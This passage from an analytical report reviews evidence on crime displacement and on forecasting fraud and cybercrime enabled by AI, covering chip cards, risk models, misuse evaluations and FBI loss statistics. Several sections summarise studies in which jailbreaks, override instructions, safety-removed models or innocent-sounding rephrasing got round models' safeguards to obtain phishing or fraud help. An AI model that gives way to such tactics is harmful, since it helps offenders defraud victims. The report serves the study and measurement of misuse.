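The telephone company had resisted the $350,000 expense partly by arguing that the fraud would only move elsewhere. Bichler and Clarke found no rise in pay-phone revenue at the Port Authority's other sites, and a newspaper search turned up little about the fraud at the city's other big stations. Both checks are indirect, since nobody followed the hustlers, and neither could have detected a move to a different telephone fraud, such as cloning mobile phones so that their owners paid for the calls.

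### Chip cards and remote fraud

Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s. Shoppers typed a four-digit number instead of signing, and the chip was much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. The system did nothing for remote purchases by internet, phone or post, where the shopper only reads out or types the card details. Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, printed the losses by type of fraud, in millions of pounds:

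| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 |

Between 2004 and 2006, losses on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by £77 million while remote fraud rose by £62 million. If chip cards caused all of that rise, displacement cancelled about 80% of the reduction.

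The true share could be much lower, because remote fraud was already growing fast. By 2000 it had reached 142 times its 1991 level (Levi and Handley, 2002). The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that remote fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%. Remote fraud may therefore have grown as much without the new cards. Britain converted its shops within a couple of years, which left no control group to test this.

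The move of card fraud abroad is easier to see. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries without chip-and-PIN, such as the United States. The payments association Apacs found that fraud committed abroad with British cards had risen by 126% in a year, according to the news report *UK card fraud on the rise*. This explains why counterfeit losses were higher in 2008 than before chip-and-PIN was introduced.

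That route did not last. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, now reports that counterfeit losses have fallen 95% over 20 years. Remote fraud persisted, with losses of £215 million in the first half of 2025, and UK Finance describes criminals tricking customers into giving them one-time codes, as in the phishing script. Lost and stolen cards also became a problem again, with losses passing £96 million in 2016, according to *Not Just a Card-Not-Present Problem* (2018), a post from the US Federal Reserve system.

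Total losses in the three categories fell from £395 million in 2004 to £369 million in 2005, then rose to £552 million in 2008. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have found that the measure succeeded and displaced only a modest amount of fraud. For *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification*, Finch (2011) interviewed fraudsters in 2004 and again in 2009 to learn how they had adapted.

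### What the reviews counted

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, so the review contains more than 570 separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks them down as follows:

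| Kind | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The balance in the bottom row, which criminologists often cite to argue that displacement is no more likely than diffusion, depends on the spatial checks. The other 300 checks are less reassuring, with displacement appearing 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%. They are probably the better guide to AI-enabled crime, because online fraud doesn't move from street to street.

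The percentages also do not establish that blocked offenders caused the rise, because reviewers recorded only whether the data were ["consistent with"](#) displacement.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* advises readers to use the numbers only as a general guide. The table also gives how often displacement appeared but not how large it was. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of spatial displacement with the gain from the intervention in only 13 studies, where displacement was smaller on average.

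How often displacement appears also depends on whether one counts studies or individual checks for it. An earlier Dutch review by René Hesseling covered 55 studies and found some displacement in 33 of them, or 60%, though never enough to cancel the benefit. Catherine Phillips, who re-examined published evaluations in 2011, found some in 63% of cases and argued that criminologists had too readily accepted that it is rare. These figures are compatible with Guerette and Bowers's 26%, because a study that makes several checks counts as showing displacement if even one is positive.

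Later reviews combined the measured effects instead of counting studies' conclusions, and found that the benefits of prevention were at least as likely to spread to nearby places as crime was to be displaced. The European Crime Prevention Network's overview *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) likewise concludes that offenders giving up and benefits spreading often outweigh displacement.

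Most of this evidence concerns streets and neighbourhoods close to a project, over short periods. A typical evaluation would miss a burglar who moves across the city or takes a year to learn another kind of crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The reviews contain little evidence about online offenders, and they may also have missed street offenders who moved to online crime.

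### Does AI make switching cheaper?

Many blocked offenders stop rather than switch to another target or crime. They may not know how to commit another crime, may find unfamiliar places and methods risky, or may lack the time to learn. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

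AI could make it easier in several ways for offenders to switch targets or methods. With AI translation, a gang blocked in one country could write to potential victims in another the same day. A chatbot can also explain an unfamiliar fraud or draft a new cover story. An AI agent that tests thousands of accounts could quickly find the unprotected ones. That would weaken diffusion of benefits, the drop in crime against targets a safeguard doesn't cover, which depends partly on offenders not knowing where the safeguard ends.

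A simple example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a new kind of target is worth £300 to each blocked offender, and the cost of switching to it is spread evenly across offenders from nothing to £2,400. If offenders switch when the target is worth more than the cost, one in eight switches. If AI halves everyone's cost, one in four switches, and if it cuts the cost to a quarter, half do. With the payment check that blocks 90 of 100 thefts, the total including displaced thefts would be about 21 at the old rate of displacement, 33 if costs halve and 55 if they fall to a quarter. A forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of up to 2.6.

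No published evaluation appears to have compared displacement among offenders with and without AI, so AI's effect on displacement is unknown. The evaluations that Guerette and Bowers counted all predate chatbots. The closest older evidence concerns instructions for defeating immobilisers, which were available on the internet by 2016. Morgan and colleagues found little sign that these had affected vehicle theft, which was still near its historic low. They could not tell whether this was because fewer people wanted to steal cars, because having to buy equipment in advance put off casual thieves, or because word had not spread yet. This evidence may not apply to AI agents, which may do the work that a manual leaves to the reader.

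AI probably matters least for offenders who already adapted to new security without it. The pay-phone hustlers quickly found a way around the first block, and card counterfeiters moved their business abroad within a few years. AI would make a bigger difference to casual offenders who used to give up when a target was secured. They would still need money mules or some other way to cash out, which a chatbot can't supply.

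Safeguards can also spread faster than they used to. Immobilisers took between 8 and 14 years to reach half of all vehicles, and thieves kept stealing those without them. Apple's activation lock, which makes a stolen iPhone hard to reuse, reached almost 80% of iPhones within three months of its release in 2013. Morgan and colleagues report that thefts from the person in England and Wales rose by 7% in the year before the release and fell by 24% in the year after, with no obvious jump in other kinds of theft. If every bank adopted a payment check in the same month, a phishing gang would have no easier bank to move to, however easily AI let it switch. If banks adopted the check one at a time over several years, the gang would have time to move, and easier switching would make past displacement rates too low to use as forecasts.

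## Laboratory tests and risk models built on AI capability

Immobilisers, lockdowns and chip cards provide little evidence about what happens when offenders' tools improve and the targets stay the same. Capability-based forecasters can study that case before any crime happens by testing an AI model as soon as it exists, whereas crime statistics arrive months or years after a crime.

Another argument for the method is that it captures how small improvements compound. An offence with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each of nine steps by 1.1, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. A forecaster who looked at only one step would see a small improvement.

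### Turning a solved task into a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. The paper defines scenarios, each with a type of offender, target and attack. Its model includes the number of offenders, how many attempts they make, the chance of success and the loss per success, and it splits the chance of success into steps. The values for a world without AI come from incident reports, historical rates and expert review.

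Next they rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that a criminal group has full access to an AI model, and that the task is the hardest one the model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely the group is to complete a given step of the crime, taking into account everything else such a model could probably do. Their answers link benchmark scores to probabilities, and forecasters can reuse the link when a new model comes out, whereas they would have to repeat a trial with human subjects.

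The work is slow. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For its other eight cyber scenarios, SaferAI instead used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different job descriptions.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad starting estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and a planted error is probably easier to spot than an honest mistake.

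### A ransomware gang with and without AI

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In one ransomware scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom.

The researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", crews that use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person groups, 80 of those attacked companies of this size, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of those got in through software flaws. The last number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. They estimated that each group made 200 attempts per year, a compromise between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. There is little direct evidence on attempts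 because criminals rarely publish their failures.

Nine uncertain steps, from breaking in (60%) to encrypting the files (80%), multiply to a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the rest is the ransom, averaged over the 30% of victims who pay and the 70% who do not. The annual loss is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million

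SaferAI rounds the loss per attack to $0.8 million and arrives at $102 million.

The simulated experts then estimated the same factors for two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the hacking exercises in Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench, a benchmark made from 40 real software flaws. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The table gives the product of the experts' most likely values for each level, calculated as in the baseline.

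| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Average loss per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Annual loss | $104m | $258m | $590m |

Most of the rise in the middle column comes from a higher chance of success, spread across several steps. The chance of breaking in rises from 60% to 66%, of running malicious code from 50% to 61%, and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 76%. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the right-hand column may now be the better guide.

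Multiplying the most likely values does not show how unsure the experts were. SaferAI therefore ran a simulation 100,000 times, each time picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplying the values. For the AI of October 2025, the most common result was about $103 million, with 5% of results below $9 million and 5% above $1.7 billion. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the most common result was $196 million, and the corresponding range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average, whereas the $102 million baseline is a simple product, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference.

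The top of the range is 200 times the bottom, which makes it very hard to prove wrong. SaferAI's researchers rightly say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and none appears, that is strong evidence against the model. But almost any annual loss would be compatible with this scenario. The range also covers only uncertainty about the average, so it leaves out much of the risk from rare, very large attacks.

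The nine human experts also estimated this scenario, and they expected much larger increases in losses than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. The two groups had similar views of how much AI helps an attack, and the simulated experts' probabilities for the steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The gap came from estimates of how much crime would follow, with the simulated experts giving figures up to 70% lower for the numbers of groups and attempts and the size of losses. The human experts also disagreed most with one another on these quantities.

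The benchmarks are a poor fit for some steps. Neither tests negotiation, so SaferAI used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, as the indicator for ransom negotiation. The simulated experts reasoned that payment depends mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and that offline backups are a main reason encryption fails to cause damage. An opportunity theorist would have chosen the same factors. The model holds these defences fixed as AI improves, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. To account for AI companies' safeguards, the researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an offender gets unrestricted access.

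### Phishing emails sent to volunteers

A trial with human subjects can replace some of the experts' guesses with a measurement. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested six leading models and found that several models' safeguards did almost nothing to stop certain jailbreaks. They then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers, and the emails deceived 11% of them. With so small a group, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 18%.

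The 11% is a success rate, but a forecaster needs the uplift over emails that people write without AI. If human-written emails would have deceived 8% of the same volunteers, the uplift would be three percentage points, and a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial also covers only the opening of a fraud, not the later steps in the bank phishing script.

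AI could increase fraud even if its emails were no more persuasive than a human's. Heiding and Lermen argue that the larger change is economic, because AI lets offenders write in languages they do not speak and build trust with many victims at once. Each offender would then make more attempts. A test of how many recipients fall for one email cannot measure that increase.

### Starting from the crime

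The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how this government body studies criminal misuse of AI. Its staff start with the crime, working with the government's specialists in serious crime to identify the stages of an offence at which AI could make criminals more successful or let them reach more victims. They then test whether models have reached an "inflection point" at those stages. They pay particular attention to models' ability to generate realistic audio, images and video, to plan over many steps, and to act without supervision.

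Besides formal tests, the institute runs exercises in which subject experts play criminals, and analyses anonymised, openly available records of how people use AI. The records help because they contain real requests, including attempts to get round safeguards. They probably miss many careful offenders, who have good reason to avoid services that keep logs.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this programme at the institute. Earlier researchers had shown, for example, that AI could write phishing messages to more than 600 Members of Parliament, but had not checked whether criminals work that way. Mai and colleagues therefore worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build scenarios for romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft.

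The researchers divided each scenario into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. A model received all twelve questions in sequence, so each answer could build on the earlier ones. They varied the imagined offender's technical skill, whether the criminal purpose was explicit in the questions, and whether the model also received an instruction meant to override its safeguards. They tested 14 models in 20,088 configurations and ran each configuration five times.

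A separate AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether an offender could use the material directly, and "information access" whether it went beyond a web search. On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, while 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6% of answers contained material ready for immediate use. Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models offer little uplift for fraud unless offenders make a considerable effort to defeat the safeguards.

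The choice of model had the largest effect on actionability. When the questions sounded innocent, a small version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed scored highest, at 3.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored lowest, at 1.45. The scores therefore reflect both what a model can do and what its safeguards allow, and a forecaster needs to separate the two. Neither of the two models without safeguards was among the most capable in the test, so the results do not show what offenders could get from a strong model with its safeguards removed.

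Averages also understate what a persistent offender can obtain. Among the models without safeguards, 22.5% of answers contained ready-to-use material. If each answer were an independent draw, ten attempts would produce at least one such answer 92% of the time:

1 − 0.775¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real answers are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. But offenders can choose the most helpful model and rephrase their questions. Innocent-sounding questions raised scores by an average of 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access, while the override instructions made almost no difference.

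Other features of the test probably led it to understate how much AI can help with fraud. It covered only text, although much reported AI fraud uses images or video, and its questions were fixed in advance, so testers could not follow up on a promising answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison with a web search relied on experts' judgement, so this test did not measure uplift directly either.

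### Why offenders may leave a capability unused

Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a test score is weak evidence of risk without an account of who would use the capability and why. They expect offenders to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, is easy to use, or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on how dangerous the adopters are, whether the tool makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

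Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of their responses were correct. The researchers rated the risk as moderate, lower than the capability results alone might suggest, because the answers mostly help people who already have technical skills do familiar things faster.

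Phishing is the paper's main example of a gap between what AI can do and what criminals use it for. AI-written emails seem to meet the conditions for adoption, yet the paper reports no surge in reported phishing in the year after ChatGPT appeared. One industry count of phishing fell suddenly in 2023, and the group that compiles it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If so, phishing gangs were short of web addresses rather than well-written emails.

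Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammer doesn't waste hours on sceptics. If he is right, a benchmark of how convincingly a model writes would measure the wrong skill. But his argument depends on conversations taking up the scammer's time. If an AI system does the talking, sceptics take up almost none of that time, and a more plausible first message may become worth sending.

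Security researchers have overestimated criminal adoption before. Since 2013 they have published thousands of papers on "adversarial examples", images altered by calculation so that an AI system misreads them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which criminals used the technique to harm a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

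This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a crime forecast, but the case study supports a narrower conclusion. The models it tested gave wrong or incomplete answers about half the time, and the study expected accuracy to rise. It said a freely downloadable model without safety training that scored much higher would be more concerning. Its judgement of moderate risk therefore depended partly on capability and applies to models that developers have long since replaced.

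### Ceilings and sudden jumps

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. On this view, broad testing works as an early warning, because a capability that looks impractical can quickly become useful when technology or circumstances change. They answer that researchers cannot test everything and need some way to set priorities.

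The reply is stronger if capability is treated as a ceiling. Suppose that a share a of offenders adopt an AI tool and that each of them then commits u times as many crimes. Total crime is multiplied by

1 + a(u − 1)

If a tool lets offenders commit ten times as many crimes and 5% of them use it, crime rises by 45%. If half of them use the same tool, crime rises to 5.5 times its old level. A capability test estimates u, the limit that crime approaches as adoption spreads. That estimate would be a poor forecast of this year's crime, but it would show what could happen if the tool became easier to use. Crime could exceed this limit, because a good enough tool may also attract people who were not offenders before.

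Thresholds are another reason crime may not track test scores. If an attack has six steps, five of which succeed 80% of the time and one only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.3% of the time. If AI raises the five easier steps to 95%, the attack still succeeds less than 0.8% of the time. If a later model then raises the hard step to 50%, the attack's success rate jumps to 39%. Test scores could therefore improve steadily for years while crime hardly changed, and a forecaster who relied on the crime figures would badly underestimate crime in the year of the jump.

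The simulated experts in SaferAI's study judged that the AI of October 2025 could not give meaningful help with the sophisticated break-in needed to attack a large electricity network, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. They predicted this threshold, which the study did not observe.

The threshold argument can be used to excuse any failed forecast. If crime does not rise, the forecaster can say that the threshold is still ahead. To make the forecast testable, the forecaster must name the step that holds the crime back and the test result that would show AI can do it. The step must also be one that AI can do. A model that holds a perfect phone conversation could remove the bottleneck in a romance scam, but it would not find money mules for a bank phishing gang.

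## Crime statistics before and after generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Offenders could use it from that day, while bank accounts and the checks protecting them stayed the same. The release therefore changed offenders' capabilities but not their opportunities, the reverse of the lockdowns. If AI capability drives crime, the statistics should differ before and after that date.

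### The jump in late 2022

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for such a difference with an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the counts before an event and another to the counts after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the event. Their equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × release + β₃ × time since release + εₜ

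Here Yₜ is the number of reports in week t, β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the release. The release variable is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the jump at the release. β₃ is the change in the weekly trend after the release, and εₜ is the variation the model does not explain.

Luu and Samuel applied the equation to data from two public websites. On AbuseIPDB, administrators report internet addresses that they have seen sending spam, attacking servers or misbehaving in other ways. The data contain about 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. On Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams, and the data contain 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

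| Coefficient | AbuseIPDB, addresses per week | Chainabuse, scam reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

By the end of November 2022, after about 48 weeks, the old trend on AbuseIPDB had reached 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110, or about 4.6 million addresses a week. The jump of 1.12 million was about 24% of that level. On Chainabuse, the old trend had reached about 950 reports a week after 100 weeks, so the jump of 722 was about 76% of that level.

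After the jump, reported addresses fell by about 2,600 a week. The old trend would have risen by 14,110 a week, so the gap between it and the actual counts shrank by 16,670 a week. By the end of October 2023 about 70% of the jump had gone and reports were about 6% above the old trend, though Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial next to the jump. Scam reports grew by about 14 a week after the release, and by October 2023 they were about twice as high as their own earlier trend implied.

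The later growth in scam reports is less certain than it looks. Neighbouring weeks resemble each other, with a correlation of about 0.65, so 145 weeks of data contain roughly as much information as 30 independent weeks. Luu and Samuel reran the analysis with a model that allows for this correlation and controls for the price of Bitcoin, since high prices attract both investors and thieves. They still found a jump, of about 700 reports a week with a plausible range of 58 to 1,342, but could no longer distinguish the change in trend from zero.

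The Chainabuse line also adds up to only about 163,000 reports over the whole period, far fewer than the total of 281,115. In an ordinary regression with a constant, the fitted values add up to the total in the data, so the regression seems to have left many reports out.

### Other explanations for the jump

A new tool is unlikely to cause an immediate jump in reported crime, because offenders have to hear about it, work out how to use it and change how they operate, and victims have to notice the crime and report it. A romance scam can take months before any money moves. AI's effect should therefore start small and grow, appearing mostly in β₃. The opposite happened in the AbuseIPDB data.

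Luu and Samuel suggest that the AbuseIPDB figures fell back because people became more aware of AI scams and security software improved. A change in reporting could also have produced this pattern. AbuseIPDB accepts automatic reports from security systems, so one large network that connected its software in late 2022 could have raised the count within a week. They also say that the increase probably includes addresses reported for harmless activity such as web scraping.

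The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its collapse locked many customers out of their money and gave more people a reason to look for somewhere to report a loss. Fraudsters also often approach people who have lost money and offer to recover it for a fee. Luu and Samuel's equation allows only one break, on a date they chose in advance, so it would attribute most of a jump on 11 November to ChatGPT. Controlling for the Bitcoin price doesn't solve this, because the price doesn't measure how many customers lost access to their money.

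Voluntary reports to Chainabuse may also have increased because more people heard of the site and more partner organisations sent victims to it. The break date is debatable too. Luu and Samuel describe ChatGPT as the first commercial generative AI model, but OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020.

A comparison series would help to separate these explanations. Luu and Samuel mention that adding one strengthens the method but did not use one. It could consist of reports that depend on the same website but concern a crime that chatbots do little to help, such as automated password guessing, which software could do long before 2022. If reports of password guessing also jumped by 24%, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also move the break to each of the other weeks in the data and check whether 30 November still produces the largest jump.

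Luu and Samuel warn readers to interpret causality with caution. Their results are decent evidence that reports rose around the end of 2022, but the shape of the AbuseIPDB series and the timing of FTX's collapse make it doubtful that ChatGPT caused the rise.

### How much malicious email AI writes

Victims' reports rarely reveal whether an offender used AI, but the text of an email sometimes does. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. They examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught.

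Nobody can tell for certain whether a person wrote a particular email. Hao and colleagues got round this by noting that almost nobody used AI to write emails before ChatGPT, so anything that a detector flags in older mail is a false alarm. They ran three detectors and calibrated them on old emails and on AI emails that they had generated themselves. With both error rates in hand, a researcher can correct the raw result:

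AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, suppose a detector flags 46% of emails, including 90% of those AI wrote and 1% of the rest. The true share written by AI is then (0.46 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 51%.

Using their most precise detector, Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in their data. In business email compromise, criminals pose as someone such as a manager or supplier to trick a company into transferring money. Both shares had risen steadily since ChatGPT's release and are probably higher now.

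The study covers only emails that Barracuda caught, and most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares may differ for other emails and in other countries. The false-alarm rate comes from older emails, so if people who write without AI have picked up some of its phrasing since 2022, that rate is too low and the estimated share is too high.

A rising AI share doesn't necessarily mean more crime. Suppose that offenders used to send 1,000 spam emails and AI now writes 51% of the total. If the total is still 1,000, AI has replaced 510 emails that people would have written. If people still write 1,000 emails and AI adds to them, the total is 1,000 ÷ 0.49, or about 2,040. A 51% share is therefore compatible with either no growth or a doubling. For business email compromise, where the AI share is 14%, the same reasoning gives a rise of between zero and 16%.

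Much of offenders' AI use seems to replace earlier ways of doing the same work. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others. Attackers also appeared to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. Offenders were already writing and rewording such messages before AI.

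AI can also personalize phishing emails, something bulk spammers used to skip. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this in an experiment with 7,700 participants. Researchers used each person's email address to search the web and automatically generated a message tailored to that person. These messages had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails. The gain was similar whether people or AI had written the generic ones.

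The uplift came from researching each target, which used to take too much work for bulk phishing. Having AI write a generic email added little. If offenders personalised a tenth of their emails and each of those drew three times as many clicks, total clicks would rise by 20%. A figure such as "51% of spam" doesn't distinguish offenders who use AI to fix spelling from those who use it to research each victim.

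American complaint figures for email crime have not risen with the AI share. The FBI received 298,878 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2023 and 191,561 in 2025, a fall of 36%. Reported losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. These losses rose 3% over the two years, while losses from all internet crime rose 67%.

Phishing losses grew from $19 million to $216 million but were still only 1% of the total. The phishing counts need careful reading because complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 while the overall number fell, which probably reflects a change in how the FBI records complaints or ages. The figures for business email compromise are steadier and a better match for Hao and colleagues' estimate. Given these figures, AI-written text is unlikely to have had a large effect on that crime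 by 2025.

### American losses before and after 2022

Total losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Whether this is an acceleration depends on what a forecaster in 2022 would have expected.

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that rate had continued, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, almost twice the actual figure. If losses had instead kept growing by the same dollar amount, about $3 billion a year, they would have reached $19.5 billion, and the actual figure is 7% higher. Growth after ChatGPT therefore slowed sharply relative to the percentage trend but accelerated slightly relative to the dollar trend. The years 2020 to 2022 are also a poor baseline because the pandemic had moved so much of daily life online.

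The FBI's AI category gives a more direct estimate, but only for 2025, the first year the FBI recorded it. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. The $893 million in the AI category would account for about 21% of that increase if all of it was new in 2025 and none of the victims would have lost money without AI. The true contribution of these cases is smaller, because AI-enabled fraud already existed in 2024 and some of the offenders would have succeeded without AI.

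The same calculation for individual crimes gives the following limits. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Type of crime | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | AI-tagged, 2025 | AI-tagged as share of 2024–25 growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,570 | 6,571 | 8,649 | 632 | 30% |
| Business email compromise | 2,947 | 2,770 | 3,047 | 30 | 11% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 925 | 1,465 | 2,135 | 19 | 3% |
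| Romance and confidence fraud | 653 | 672 | 929 | 19 | 7% |
| Government impersonation | 394 | 406 | 798 | 7 | 2% |
| All internet crime | 12,500 | 16,600 | 20,877 | 893 | 21% |

Losses from government impersonation almost doubled in a year, but losses in cases where victims mentioned AI equalled only 2% of the increase. Cloned voices and better scripts may have contributed to more of the increase than victims realised. It is equally plausible that gangs already running call centres switched to a cover story that worked better.

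Investment, tech support and government impersonation frauds, which depend on long conversations or phone calls, grew much more between 2023 and 2025 than business email compromise. A capability forecaster could have predicted this pattern from AI's growing ability to hold a conversation, but it does not show that AI was responsible, because forced labour also lowers the cost of long conversations. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use victims of human trafficking as forced labour.

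The growth in losses came mostly from more complaints. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 859,532 complaints for 2024 and 1,008,597 for 2025, a rise of 17%, while the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. The 22,364 AI-tagged complaints account for at most 15% of the increase in complaints.

AI-tagged complaints have an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference reflects the kinds of crime involved. Investment fraud, which has high losses, makes up 19% of AI-tagged complaints and 7% of complaints overall. The average loss was $145,000 for AI-tagged investment fraud and $118,000 for all investment fraud. AI-tagged romance and tech support frauds had lower average losses than all frauds of the same type. If AI greatly increased the loss per victim, the gap within each type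 of fraud would be clearer.

### What the AI tag misses and what it adds

The FBI applies the tag when a complaint refers to AI. The tag therefore misses AI use that victims did not notice, and it can include cases in which the offender used no AI. For instance, a complaint about a fake fund that advertised "AI trading" refers to AI even if a person wrote the whole advertisement.

The FBI's own figures for AI-tagged complaints do not fully match either. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, while the headline totals are 22,364 complaints and $893 million. Complaints with no crime type probably account for the difference.

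The limit of 21% depends on how often victims recognise AI. Assuming there are no false tags, if victims recognise it half the time, losses in AI-enabled cases are $1.8 billion, or 42% of the year's growth. If they recognise it one time in five, the losses are about $4.5 billion, more than the entire growth. The tag therefore sets a useful limit only if victims notice AI in more than about a fifth of cases, and nobody has measured how often they do.

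The FBI's cryptocurrency tag covers $11.4 billion, or 54% of all losses, compared with 4% for its AI tag. This gap exaggerates how much more the payment route matters than AI, because victims almost always know how they paid but often can't tell who or what wrote to them. The raw comparison would appeal to an opportunity forecaster, since cryptocurrency lets offenders avoid banks' payment checks.

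In September 2026 the City of London Police published the first annual assessment of Report Fraud, the national reporting centre that replaced Action Fraud. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor in 193 reports in the 2024–25 financial year and 956 in 2025–26. Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest part, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which public figures appeared to endorse an investment.

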